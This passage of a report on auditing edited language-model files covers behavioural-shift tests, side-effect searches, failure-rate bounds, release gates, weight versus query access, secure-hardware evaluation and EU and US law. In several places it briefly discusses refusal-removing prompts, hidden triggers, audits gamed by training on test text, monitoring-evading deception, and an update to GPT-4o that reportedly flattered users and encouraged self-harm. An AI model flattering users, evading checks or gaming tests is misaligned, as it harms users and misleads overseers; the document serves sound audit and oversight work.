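The auditor in this example chose the number of requests in advance. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) introduces a test that can stop as soon as there is enough evidence of a change. It needs only the models' answers, so it also works on a model that a company hosts without sharing the weights.

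The test treats evidence as winnings from a series of bets:

1. Choose a scoring function that rates an answer from 0 to 1, for instance by how toxic it is. Also choose a tolerance, ε, for how far the distribution of scores may shift. The bettor starts with a stake of 1.
2. Give the same new prompt to the baseline and the edited model, and score both answers. Call the scores b and b′.
3. Feed each score into a small neural network, φ, which has learned from earlier prompts to tell the two models' scores apart.
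4. Multiply the stake by (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / exp(ε).
5. If the stake has reached 20, stop and report a change. Otherwise, train the network on the new scores as well and return to step 2.

Suppose ε is 0.01. If the network's outputs differ by 0.2 in the expected direction, the stake grows by a factor of 1.2 / exp(0.01), or about 1.19. A stake that starts at 1 would need 18 such results in a row to reach 20. If the outputs are equal, the stake shrinks by about 1%.

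Dividing by exp(ε) controls false alarms. The test measures the shift as the largest average difference that any permitted network could produce between the two sets of scores. If the shift is at most ε, the average of 1 + φ(b) − φ(b′) is at most 1 + ε, which is never more than exp(ε), so the stake can't grow on average after the division. Ville's inequality then limits the chance of the stake ever reaching 20 to at most 5%, even if the auditor checks the result after every prompt.

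#### Toxicity and translation

Richter and colleagues first set the tolerance to zero and removed the safety training from Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral models, saving ten altered versions of each. For Llama 3, the test detected even the versions closest to the original in almost 80% of runs, using up to 2,000 prompts. The test raised false alarms less than 5% of the time when they compared a model with itself using different random seeds.

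They then fine-tuned five versions of Llama 3, each on a different group of unrelated tasks. They set a strict tolerance of 0.0038, the shift caused by changing only the sampling settings. The test detected all five versions at low tolerances, but detected each one less often as the tolerance approached its true shift. The most toxic version had been trained to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences. It was more toxic than a version deliberately trained to refuse less, so the subject of the training data was a poor guide to the side effects.

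For translation, the tolerance was 0.0072, the shift that comes from adding worked examples to the prompt. The test compared Llama 3 with a different model, Aya-23-8B, and detected the difference in nearly every run after only 100 prompts. Aya translated better, with an average score of 0.297 on BLEU, a measure of similarity to a reference translation, against Llama 3's 0.168. An alarm therefore means only that behaviour has changed, possibly for the better.

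#### Why the absence of an alarm is not a pass

The test looks for evidence of a change, so it can miss one if there are too few prompts. The auditor can use it to reject a bad file early but needs a non-inferiority test to accept a good one.

The test also compares only the overall distribution of scores, so it can miss the loss of one warning if the edited model gains another. The researchers acknowledge that the test isn't designed to find isolated changes such as backdoors, and that some behaviour, such as deception, is hard to score.

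Auditors also have to decide how large a behavioural shift to tolerate. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) makes this threshold depend on the measure and the application, and gives 10 percentage points as an example. A ten-point change might be acceptable in a trivia score, but a ten-point fall in how often a model refuses requests for help with poisoning clearly would not be.

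#### Later work

Researchers have since extended this approach. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) recasts many evaluation questions as formal tests, and warns that adversaries could use its procedure to evade detection. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) deals with audits that adapt as they go. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) uses betting to monitor an ongoing data stream.

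*Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) examines whether a fairness audit of a hosted model is still valid later if the model's name stays the same. The provider still served only one of the four models from the first round under the same name in the second round. For a customer who can't hash the weights, repeating a behavioural test is one of the few ways to notice that a provider has changed the model.

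### Searching for unexpected side effects

The tests so far require someone to guess what might go wrong. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, use other language models to look for differences that nobody predicted.

The software groups related prompts and collects free-form answers from the baseline and the edited model. For each group, one language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and writes a hypothesis about how the two models differ. A second language model receives the hypothesis and new answers, without labels showing which model wrote each one, and scores how well each answer fits the hypothesis. The software keeps a hypothesis only if these scores separate the two models better than chance, with a correction intended to keep false discoveries to about 5%. Finally, a language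 model summarises the recurring themes.

The method was tested on two identical models, one of which was secretly instructed to adopt a persona, such as a moral nihilist or someone who wants power. Across 36 personas, the method found the right difference in every run, even without prompts about that persona. On average, 65% of the prompt groups revealed the difference. For opposition to LGBTQ rights, only 10% did, apparently because the model rarely expressed that view even when instructed to.

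#### What ten ROME edits did

The case closest to our supplier's is a Llama3-8B model with ten ROME edits. A standard test of personality and values, which compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", showed almost no change. The search validated about 41 of 135 hypotheses on prompts from the same source, 37 of 50 on prompts about people and groups, and 13 of 15 on questions about misconceptions.

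Some of the differences were strange. The edited model often drifted into politics in Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, and it described entertainers as political figures. One edit had inserted Tirana, the capital of Albania, as the place where Abel Seyler lived when he died. The edited model's outputs also seemed more likely to endorse dominance and to justify harm or deception.

The evidence for the drift in subject matter is fairly convincing, because that drift matches the content of the edits, but the evidence for a change in ethics is weaker. A validated hypothesis is a description that helps to tell the models apart, but it often combines several differences, and some of them may be wrong. Pope and colleagues did not test the summary's themes separately. The differences on the personality prompts were also modest, with an average AUROC of 0.63. The usual locality score was only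 0.80, so conventional tests would have detected some of the damage.

#### What the search can find

The search is cheap, at about $0.10 per hypothesis in language-model fees for the edited model, or roughly $20 for all 200. Its results depend on the choice of prompts, however. In a model that had unlearned the Harry Potter books, it validated no differences on the personality prompts, but about 10 of 50 on prompts that asked the model to complete statements about people and groups. The supplier should therefore include many prompts about medicines.

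The search also misses rare changes. The weakest differences it validated in the edited model had an AUROC of about 0.58. Suppose the second language model recognises every affected answer and guesses on the rest. If a share f of answers is affected, the AUROC is 0.5 + f/2, so an edit has to affect about one answer in six within a group to reach 0.58. The search would almost certainly miss an edit that reversed one warning in a hundred.

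### What zero failures in 3,000 prompts means

A large number of prompts can put a limit on rarer failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

No failures in 3,000 prompts therefore puts the failure rate below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. A few failures raise the limit quickly:

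| Failures in 3,000 prompts | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% |
| 1 | 0.16% |
| 2 | 0.21% |
| 5 | 0.35% |

A rate of 0.1% isn't necessarily safe. If customers ask 100,000 questions a month, it still allows about 100 failures.

The calculation assumes the prompts are independent. If the auditor writes ten versions of each of 300 questions, and all ten always succeed or fail together, the test contains only 300 independent results and the limit rises from 0.1% to 1%. The calculation also assumes the auditor recognises every failure. If the auditor misses one failure in five, the limit rises from 0.1% to 0.125%.

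#### Other users

The limit applies only to prompts drawn the same way as the test prompts. Suppose 30 of the test prompts (1%) are hurried lists of brand names. Zero failures in those 30 is compatible with a failure rate of up to 9.5% on such lists. A hospital where every nurse types this way could see almost one failure in ten, even though the audit's overall result is correct.

The auditor can reduce this problem by testing each important group of users separately, but establishing a 0.1% limit for each of five groups takes 3,000 prompts per group. These tests would still not cover a group that nobody included, or one whose habits have changed since the test.

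#### Adversarial prompts

Testing on random prompts reveals little about how the model behaves under deliberate attack. Suppose one prompt in a million removes the model's refusals. A test of 3,000 random prompts has a 99.7% chance of missing every such prompt, and ordinary users will rarely type one. But an attacker can search for one, reuse it and publish it. The failure rate among the attacker's prompts is then close to 100%.

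The auditor needs people or software that actively look for failures and learn from each attempt, because more random prompts won't solve this problem. If they find nothing, the auditor should report what they tried and how much effort they spent, rather than a percentage, which would suggest that they had drawn their attacks at random from a known population.

### A proportionate set of tests for the supplier

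The supplier changed one fact in one matrix, so the most likely damage is to advice about related drugs. A serious problem elsewhere is less likely but cheap to look for. A reasonable plan, on top of the perplexity test and the tests of the correction itself, would be:

| Test | Size | What a person reads |
|---|---|---|
| Changed answers on real customer questions, one per customer | 3,000 | Every answer whose meaning changed, and a sample of the rest |
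| Prediction comparison on the same questions | No extra questions | The 50 with the largest divergence at the answer |
| General abilities | One broad benchmark, plus leaflet tasks in each language | Unusual drops |
| Harmful requests, including overdoses, poisoning and forged prescriptions | 1,000 | Every request that the baseline refused and the edited model answered |
| Legitimate questions that resemble them | 1,000 | Every new refusal |
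| Side-effect search, mostly on pharmacy prompts | About 50 groups | All validated hypotheses |

These sample sizes are a judgment. If a pharmacist found no new errors in the answers to the 3,000 questions, that would put an upper bound of about 0.1% on the rate of new errors. The 1,000 harmful requests can detect a large change in refusals but not a rare one, so the auditor should also spend a few days trying to break the model. Some of the requests should ask for unusual formats, such as pseudocode.

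The supplier can skip the sequential test before release, because the auditor has both files and can plan fixed sample sizes. The test would be more useful later, if a company hosts the model and the supplier wants to know whether the model's behaviour has changed. If the supplier also releases a 4-bit version, the auditor should repeat the refusal tests and the customer questions on it.

If the supplier made a broader edit, such as fine-tuning the model on thousands of pharmacy conversations, the auditor should expand the safety tests and the side-effect search first, because any damage could be in subjects unrelated to medicine.

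## From test results to a release decision and a safety claim

The audit produces very different kinds of results, from a matching hash to a pharmacist's notes on a few dozen answers. A release gate is the rule for deciding from these results whether to release the file. The supplier and the auditor should write it down before they run any test, because a supplier with a finished file and a launch date can excuse almost any failure.

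A mistaken release is harder to undo when the supplier publishes the weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) contrast two OpenAI models in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. After an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

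### Rules for the gate

No standard prescribes a gate for edited files. This one would suit the supplier:

| Result | Decision | Exception possible? |
|---|---|---|
| A hash, tensor or template doesn't match the declaration | Refuse | No, but the supplier can correct the declaration and start again |
| The model still recommends the dangerous combination, or gives new advice that could seriously harm someone | Refuse | No |
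| The data show that the file breaks a limit | Refuse | Yes, in writing |
| The data can't settle whether the file meets a limit | Test more, up to a maximum fixed in advance, then refuse | Yes, in writing |
| Nobody could run a check, for example because there was too little Spanish text | Release only with a claim that leaves out Spanish | Not needed |
| A warning sign has no set limit, such as a large KL divergence on some prompts | A person investigates before the decision | Not needed |

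Whoever grants an exception should not have worked on the edit or be responsible for its launch date. The Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to check that a defined role approves each model for deployment and documents the approval. For the supplier, the pharmacist responsible for patient safety could fill this role.

The exception should also appear in the published claim. Suppose the upper limit on the perplexity ratio is 1.013 and the supplier promised 1.01. The supplier should say that it promised 1.01, could not show that the file met that promise, and released the file anyway for a stated reason, rather than only announce a bound of 1.02.

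Staged deployment, which Casper and colleagues discuss, is an option between refusal and publication. The developer gives partial access first and watches for unexpected uses. The supplier could host the corrected model for a few pharmacies for a month, withdraw it if a problem appeared, and otherwise publish the weights.

### What triggers a new audit

An approval should cover only the files whose hashes it lists. Any change to the weights, tokenizer, configuration or template therefore needs a new audit, although the auditor can reuse results that the change can't affect.

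A change of number format also calls for new tests, even if a repair worked perfectly in earlier ones. Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, had the language model Claude Opus 5.5 repair small networks that screen radiotherapy requests. It removed the flaw from all 16 networks in which it had found one, usually by changing about three weights. But some repairs used very large weights, and every edit with weights of 100,000 or more failed in 16-bit arithmetic. In most of these cases, the network's score became undefined and every request went to automated planning, including those that a physicist should have checked. Nusrat and Nusrat conclude that a hospital must test a repair in the arithmetic it will use and commission the repaired network again.

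Some events outside the model file should also trigger a new audit. The Cloud Security Alliance includes shifts in how people use a model among its triggers, so a hospital that adopts the pharmacy model for its wards would need new tests. Auditors should also reopen the audit if someone reports a harmful answer or if they discover that the supplier had seen the test text.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that every certificate state the conditions it rests on and lapse when those conditions change. They note that the field has no agreed measure of how large a change must be for a certificate to lapse. Requiring a new audit whenever any byte changes avoids the need for such a measure, but some of the extra work will be unnecessary.

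### How often the gate makes mistakes

If a file must pass every check to be released, and each check has at most a 5% chance of passing a file that violates its limit, then a file that violates at least one limit has at most a 5% chance of being released. For example, a file that violates the limit on refusals must pass the refusal check, which happens at most 5% of the time, and the other checks can only lower its chance of release. This bound holds however many checks there are and however their results are correlated.

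As with separate perplexity tests for each kind of text, good files bear the cost of extra checks. The table assumes that each check passes a good file 90% of the time and that the results are independent:

| Number of checks | Chance that a good file passes all of them | Increase in sample size per check to restore 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | None |
| 3 | 73% | 1.4 times |
| 5 | 59% | 1.6 times |
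| 10 | 35% | 1.8 times |
| 20 | 12% | 2.1 times |

Adding checks slowly increases the sample that each one needs, so ten checks take about 18 times as much testing as one. The extra testing means a little more computing for perplexity, but it could mean weeks of delay for answers that a pharmacist has to read. The supplier can reduce the delay by dropping checks, but must then drop the matching promises from its claim. It could also keep the small samples and accept that good files will often need a second round of testing.

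A rule that allows no failures often rejects good files. Suppose the limit on new errors is 0.1% and the edit's true rate is 0.01%, a tenth of that. With 3,000 questions and no failures allowed, the file passes 74% of the time. Allowing one failure in about 4,750 questions raises this to 92%, with the same protection against bad files.

#### Repeated submissions

The 5% applies to a single submission. If a supplier submits three files, each exactly at the limit, the chance that at least one passes is as high as 14%. The gate should therefore fix the number of attempts and divide the 5% among them. With two attempts, each check uses 97.5% confidence instead of 95%.

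#### What a pass is worth

Even if the gate passes at most 5% of files that violate a limit, more than 5% of released files may be bad. Suppose half of all submitted files are bad. If the gate passes 90% of the good files, at most about one released file in 19 is bad. If it passes only 35% of the good files, up to one in eight could be bad. Small test samples make the gate reject more good files, which inconveniences suppliers and also makes a pass weaker evidence that a file is good.

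These calculations cover only checks with a known error rate. They don't cover a few days of attempted jailbreaks, because nobody can say how often such testing will miss a weakness. Making an exception to a limit also voids the guarantee for that limit.

### Who chooses the test text

A supplier that holds the test text can privately make many attempts to pass. Suppose it scores 20 variants of its edit, each exactly at the limit, and submits the best one. If the results were independent, at least one variant would pass 64% of the time. The real figure is lower because variants of the same edit give similar results. However, the supplier could also train the model directly on the test text.

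The auditor should choose the text and keep it secret, as with the prompts that test the correction. The two sides can still agree in advance on the sources, the mixture and the number of windows. The auditor then gives the supplier a hash of the text, and reveals the text after the decision so that the supplier can confirm that nobody swapped it.

Brundage and colleagues add that developers should promise not to view, keep or train on test material without the auditor's consent. They also suggest that auditors plant distinctive strings in the material and later check whether a model has learned them. For an open-weight file, the simplest precaution is to run the tests on the auditor's own machine.

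If the test questions are secret, an auditor could choose unfair or careless ones without anyone noticing. Brundage and colleagues would let the company correct factual errors in a draft report, and would have auditors document their work well enough for another auditor to repeat it. For example, the supplier's pharmacist might reasonably dispute an expected answer, but should do so after the supplier has committed to its file.

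#### Who pays the auditor

Keeping the text secret doesn't help if the auditor wants to please the supplier. Evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they assess, and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind two bills on AI auditors, points to this conflict of interest in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Rif Saurous of the evaluation nonprofit METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

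An auditor's fee must not depend on the result, but even then the auditor may hope for the next contract. Brundage and colleagues also want lead auditors to hold no shares in the company, and audit firms to avoid depending on one client for a material share of their income. Other industries often set that threshold at 10% or 15% of a firm's fees, which may be too low for a field with so few clients. The most direct remedy is not to let the company choose its auditor. The expert panel that advised California's governor suggested that the state consider assigning auditors itself, CalMatters reports.

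### Does the auditor need the file?

The supplier will publish its weights, so it has no reason to withhold them from the auditor. A company that hosts an edited model may want to allow only queries. Different checks need different access:

| Access | Checks it allows |
|---|---|
| Answers only | The correction, refusals, changed answers and the search for side effects |
| The probability of every possible next token | All of these, plus perplexity and KL divergence |
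| The files | All of these, plus hashes, tensor comparison, tests of compressed copies and retraining tests |

*Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026) reports an experiment that supports the case for queries. Liu and Yang trained small networks on simulated patients to predict death within a month of a brain haemorrhage. The training labels for one network left out many deaths of women farmers over 65, as if their families had taken them home to die. They then asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to find groups whose predicted risk did not fit their other characteristics. Astra could run calculations in every run, but it saw the network's weights in only half of them and could only query the network for predictions in the rest.

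Astra found the group in all three runs with access to the weights and all three without it. On a control network with no such bias, it raised one false alarm in six runs, and that run had access to the weights. Liu and Yang conclude that a vendor would not need to disclose its weights for a routine audit of this kind. A short script with query access also found the group in under a second, although it put the age boundary at 70. The researchers knew what form the bias took when they designed the script's search.

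The result should carry over best to other small models that take a few numbers as input. The biased network had 209 weights and 11 inputs, so an auditor could explore its behaviour thoroughly by requesting many predictions. A language model accepts far too many prompts for that. The planted bias covered about 4% of patients, while the supplier's edit might damage advice on only one pair of drugs. Six successes in six runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 61%.

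Access to the weights doesn't solve the problem of rare flaws either. In the radiotherapy study by Nusrat and Nusrat, Claude Opus 5.5 read the weights without any tools and named the broken rule in 16 of 18 flawed networks. But it found only one of three hidden triggers, and queries also found only one. It cleared only two of five healthy networks without the researchers pressing it for an answer. This weakness matters as much as the missed triggers, because a release gate needs an auditor who can recognise a good file.

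File access helps most when there is an unedited copy to compare, and neither study gave the language model one. Subtracting two sets of weights shows exactly which tensors an edit changed. No number of queries can establish that, or that the company gives its customers the same model it gave the auditor. For a hosted model, query access is enough to test many kinds of behaviour, but the auditor shouldn't certify the declared scope of the weight change without the files or a cryptographic proof.

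### Assurance levels for audits of AI developers

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how far they can trust an audit of a company that builds the most capable models. At higher levels, the auditor relies less on the company's word:

| Level | Time and access | Example of a conclusion | What the audit can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months, with queries and some internal information | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Any deliberate concealment |
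| AAL-2 | Months, with partial access to the model's internals, documents and staff | The auditor reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release gate | Problems in systems that nobody sampled, and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Years, with full access and continuous monitoring | No undisclosed training run exceeded the agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
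| AAL-4 | Continuous, with hardware checks and unannounced inspections | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new ways to evade the checks |

They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible when they wrote in January 2026. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels.

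These levels don't fit the supplier well. Its auditor has the complete weights, which is more than an AAL-1 audit provides, but learns almost nothing about how the company works, so giving the audit an AAL number would mislead readers. The supplier should still borrow the idea of stating what the auditor took on trust. The auditor can't verify that the supplier never saw the test text or that it disclosed every failed attempt.

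### Evaluations in secure hardware

A company may refuse to hand over its weights while the auditor refuses to hand over the test questions. Secure hardware offers a way around this. A trusted execution environment is a part of a computer that the processor isolates and encrypts, so that even the machine's owner can't read what happens inside. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use one as follows:

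1. The environment starts from a published software image and creates an encryption key. The processor signs a hash of the software that is running.
2. The company and the auditor check that record. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) lists three points to check: the manufacturer's signature is valid, the hash matches approved software, and the record is fresh and not a replay of an old one.
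3. The company encrypts its model and the auditor encrypts the test code and questions, so that only the environment can open them.
4. The environment runs the tests and releases one overall result. A signed record ties this result to the hashes of the model, the code and the questions.
5. The signed record goes into a public log. When the company later serves the model from another secure environment, users can check that it is the model in the log.

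The prototype ran a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B, a model about the size of the supplier's, on Amazon's cloud. It processed 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU. The researchers put the cost at 21.7 times that of a GPU, but that figure is for an ordinary processor. The paper's prices for the secure version, $5.80 against $0.12 per 100,000 tokens, give a factor of about 48. At that price, 300-token answers to the supplier's 3,000 customer questions would cost about $50. Time is the bigger obstacle, since the answers would take nearly six days on one machine. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version that uses secure GPUs to cut the overhead to about five times.

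The design lets a company test a compressed copy in the secure environment and deploy the full model, with a signed record that the copy was made from that model. Schnabl and colleagues treat the copy's results as a valid approximation. This is risky for edited models because compression can change refusals, bring back removed knowledge or erase a small correction, so the results should count only for the version tested.

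The single overall result also doesn't suit this audit, because a pharmacist has to read individual answers. Everyone has to trust the hardware's manufacturer, too. Running the tests on several manufacturers' systems would make a false result harder to pass off, but a security breach in any one of them would be enough to leak the weights or the questions.

The technology is still at an early stage. Brundage and colleagues report that the nonprofit OpenMined has tried it with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute on NVIDIA's H100 chips, but only with small models outside production. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that secure evaluations are one to four years away and says it is unclear how well current hardware resists attack.

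### The supplier's claim and the decision

A safety claim should be stated with its evidence, the assumptions that connect the two, and the limits beyond which the claim doesn't apply. The assumptions need the most care. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make evaluation results informative outside the settings tested.

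Suppose the gate allows two submissions, and the supplier's first file fails. It warns correctly when a question starts from simvastatin, but on 80 of 300 questions that start from clarithromycin, it still allows the combination. The supplier adds a second rank-one change to the same matrix to cover that direction, updates the declared scope and submits a new file. The auditor tests it with fresh questions, and all the limits below use 97.5% confidence. The results are invented:

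| Evidence | Result | Strongest sentence it supports | Tempting sentence it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed hashes and tensor comparison | All match, and one matrix differs | "The supplier approved these files, and only the declared matrix changed." | "The files are safe." |
| Size and rank of the change | Within the declared limits, apart from rounding | "The stored change is no larger than the supplier declared." | "The model's behaviour has hardly changed." |
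| 600 new questions about the combination | No failures | "On questions like these, the model fails to warn at most about 0.6% of the time." | "The model never recommends the combination." |
| Perplexity in each language and type of text | Highest upper limit on the ratio is 1.008 | "Perplexity rose by less than 1% on each kind of text tested." | "The edit did no damage." |
| 3,000 real customer questions | No new errors | "The edit adds errors to at most about 0.12% of questions like these." | "The model answers 99.9% of questions correctly." |
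| 1,000 harmful requests | Three new harmful answers, none of them dangerous, and four new refusals | "Compliance with requests like these rose by less than half a percentage point." | "The model refuses dangerous requests." |
| Three days of attempted attacks | No attack worked only on the edited model | "Two testers found no new weakness in three days." | "Attackers can't get around the safeguards." |
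| Side-effect search on 50 groups of prompts | Validated differences only within the declared scope | "The search found no other difference that it could confirm." | "The edit has no side effects." |

The customer-question test is the easiest to misread. It counts only errors that the edit introduced, so the edited model could still make every mistake the baseline made.

The supplier can then publish this claim:

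- Claim: in the listed 16-bit files, the model warns against taking clarithromycin with simvastatin in at least 99.3% of questions like those tested. The edit adds errors to at most about 0.12% of customers' questions.
- Evidence: the results in the table, the file hashes, and the failure of the first submission.
- Assumptions: the test questions resemble those that customers ask, the pharmacist recognised every error, the supplier had not seen the test text, and users run the same software and prompt template.
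- Limits: the claim doesn't cover compressed, merged or retrained copies, languages other than English and Spanish, deliberate attacks, or errors that the baseline already made.

The supplier also wants to publish a 4-bit version. On the same 600 questions, that version allows the combination 71 times, because rounding erased part of the correction. The 4-bit version therefore fails the release gate, and no exception is possible.

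Releasing the 16-bit model is harder to justify because anyone can compress the file and get the old advice back. But the unedited model is already public and gives that advice in every format, so keeping the corrected file private would not remove the danger. The greater risk is that people will trust a compressed copy because it is labeled "corrected". The auditor therefore refuses the 4-bit version and approves the 16-bit files on condition that the download page includes a warning not to rely on the correction in compressed copies.

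## Laws and standards that bear on modified models

The supplier chose to have its file audited. None of the laws described here would have required it to test an edited model file before publishing the weights. The laws that create duties for modified models mostly apply to companies that use enormous amounts of computing power or to products for high-stakes uses such as medicine.

### The EU's compute threshold

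The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which include most large language models, separately from the products built on them. The provider of such a model, usually its developer, must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Someone who edits a model can become the provider of a new model and take on a provider's duties.

Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines, an editor becomes a provider if the edit significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models). The Commission presumes such a change when the edit takes more than one-third of the compute (the number of arithmetic operations) used to train the original. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that an editor who can't find or estimate the original figure uses a threshold of one-third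 of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and one-third of 10²³ for any other.

A rough calculation shows how far the supplier is from this threshold. Training takes about six operations per weight per token. If the baseline model has 8 billion weights and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens, the original compute was

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations,

and a third of that is 2.4 × 10²³. The most expensive part of a ROME edit is running Wikipedia text through the model to calculate the matrix C. This takes only two operations per weight per token, because the model isn't learning from the text. With 50 million tokens, it comes to 8 × 10¹⁷ operations. Other edits to the same model would compare as follows:

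| Edit | Operations | Distance from the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Remove refusals, using 500 prompts of 50 tokens to find the direction | 4 × 10¹⁴ | 600 million times below |
| Correct one fact with ROME | 8 × 10¹⁷ | 300,000 times below |
| Fine-tune on 10,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens, three times over | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ | About 170,000 times below |
| Continue training on 5 trillion new tokens | 2.4 × 10²³ | At the threshold |

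This calculation doesn't account for what the edit teaches the model. Replacing a correct warning with dangerous advice takes as many operations as the supplier's correction, and removing the model's refusals takes far fewer. A lower threshold wouldn't help much. The Commission's earlier draft set it at about 3 × 10²¹ operations, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines*, and the supplier's edit would have needed nearly 4,000 times as many operations to reach even that.

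It is less clear whether an edit below the compute threshold can ever make the editor a provider. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes a case-by-case assessment in which high compute only creates a presumption. On that reading, removing the safeguards from a very capable model might qualify as a significant change in systemic risk. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* says editors become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they use more than a third of the original compute. A small editor can reasonably rely on that answer, although neither the FAQ nor the guidelines bind a court.

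An editor that crosses the threshold would mostly have to produce documentation as a new provider. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, this documentation has to cover only the modification, including the added compute and data. An editor of a model with systemic risk takes on the full duties for such models, which include evaluating the model and notifying the Commission. The threshold does not apply to the original provider, because its later changes never create a new model (Orrick, *EU Commission*, 2025). Its existing duties continue to cover the edited version.

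### Changes to high-risk systems in the EU

The AI Act also regulates finished systems according to their use, and a small edit to a model can matter a great deal under these rules. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice held that software using a patient's data to detect drug interactions can be a medical device. Medical devices that need an outside body's assessment can be high-risk systems under the Act. The supplier's pharmacy software could be such a product, although weights on a download page are not.

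The Act's duties for high-risk systems have not yet taken effect. They will require the provider to set metrics and probabilistic thresholds that suit the system's intended purpose, then test the system against them before release. The system will also have to pass a conformity assessment, a formal check that it meets the Act's requirements.

Under the EU AI Act, a later change to a high-risk system is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment, and if it either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. The system then needs a new assessment. A customer who makes such a change becomes the provider. The definition does not depend on how much compute the change uses, so an unplanned edit to a single matrix would qualify if it lowered accuracy enough to make the system breach the Act's requirements.

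The provider can avoid repeated assessments by describing pre-determined changes, and the steps that keep the system compliant, in its original technical documentation. The Act expressly exempts such changes for systems that continue to learn after release. The supplier's model does not learn in use, so the supplier would have to rely on the general definition, which covers only changes the provider did not foresee or plan. That wording seems to exempt a planned series of manual corrections too, but the supplier should check this with the body that assesses its product.

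### US state laws on frontier models

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws for "frontier" models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ZwillGen. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports. Illinois' SB 315 takes effect on the same day, but its audit requirement starts a year later. In 2026, California also passed AB 1405, which sets up a registry of AI auditors.

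| Law | Whom it covers | Which modification creates a duty | Required test of the edited file |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Developers of frontier models | A "substantially modified" frontier model | None prescribed |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Developers of frontier models available in New York | The same | None prescribed |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Developers of frontier models | The same | None prescribed, but large developers need a yearly compliance audit |
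| AB 1405 (California) | Auditors who assess compliance with state AI law | None | None prescribed |

The supplier's baseline was trained with about 1/140 of the compute that would make it a frontier model. All three frontier laws also count the compute used for later fine-tuning and other material modifications, as Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains for SB 53, but a ROME edit uses almost none.

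#### What counts as substantial

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model", in the words of SB 53 quoted in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). In Illinois, the report lists basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. These laws do not address the danger of an edit that makes a model give bad advice about simvastatin to one patient at a time.

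None of the three laws sets a numerical threshold for "substantially modified". The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* leaves each large developer to describe, in its published safety framework, how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report. SB 53 has the same provision. Developers can therefore use tests that suit their models, but they also decide when they must write a new report.

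The laws are less clear about an outsider who edits another company's frontier model. Illinois defines a frontier developer as someone who trains a frontier model, or initiates its training, using more than 10²⁶ operations. An outsider who changes one matrix uses far fewer operations, so the law probably doesn't cover them. But the definition counts the original training run together with later modifications, so it could be read to include them.

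Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that, under New York law, companies that only use, host or build applications on other companies' models are not frontier developers. This does not fully settle whether a company that changes a model's weights is one. The original RAISE Act also covered models distilled from a frontier model, meaning those trained to imitate its outputs. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that an amendment removed this provision, so a distilled model now falls outside the law unless it crosses the compute threshold itself.

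#### The audits in Illinois

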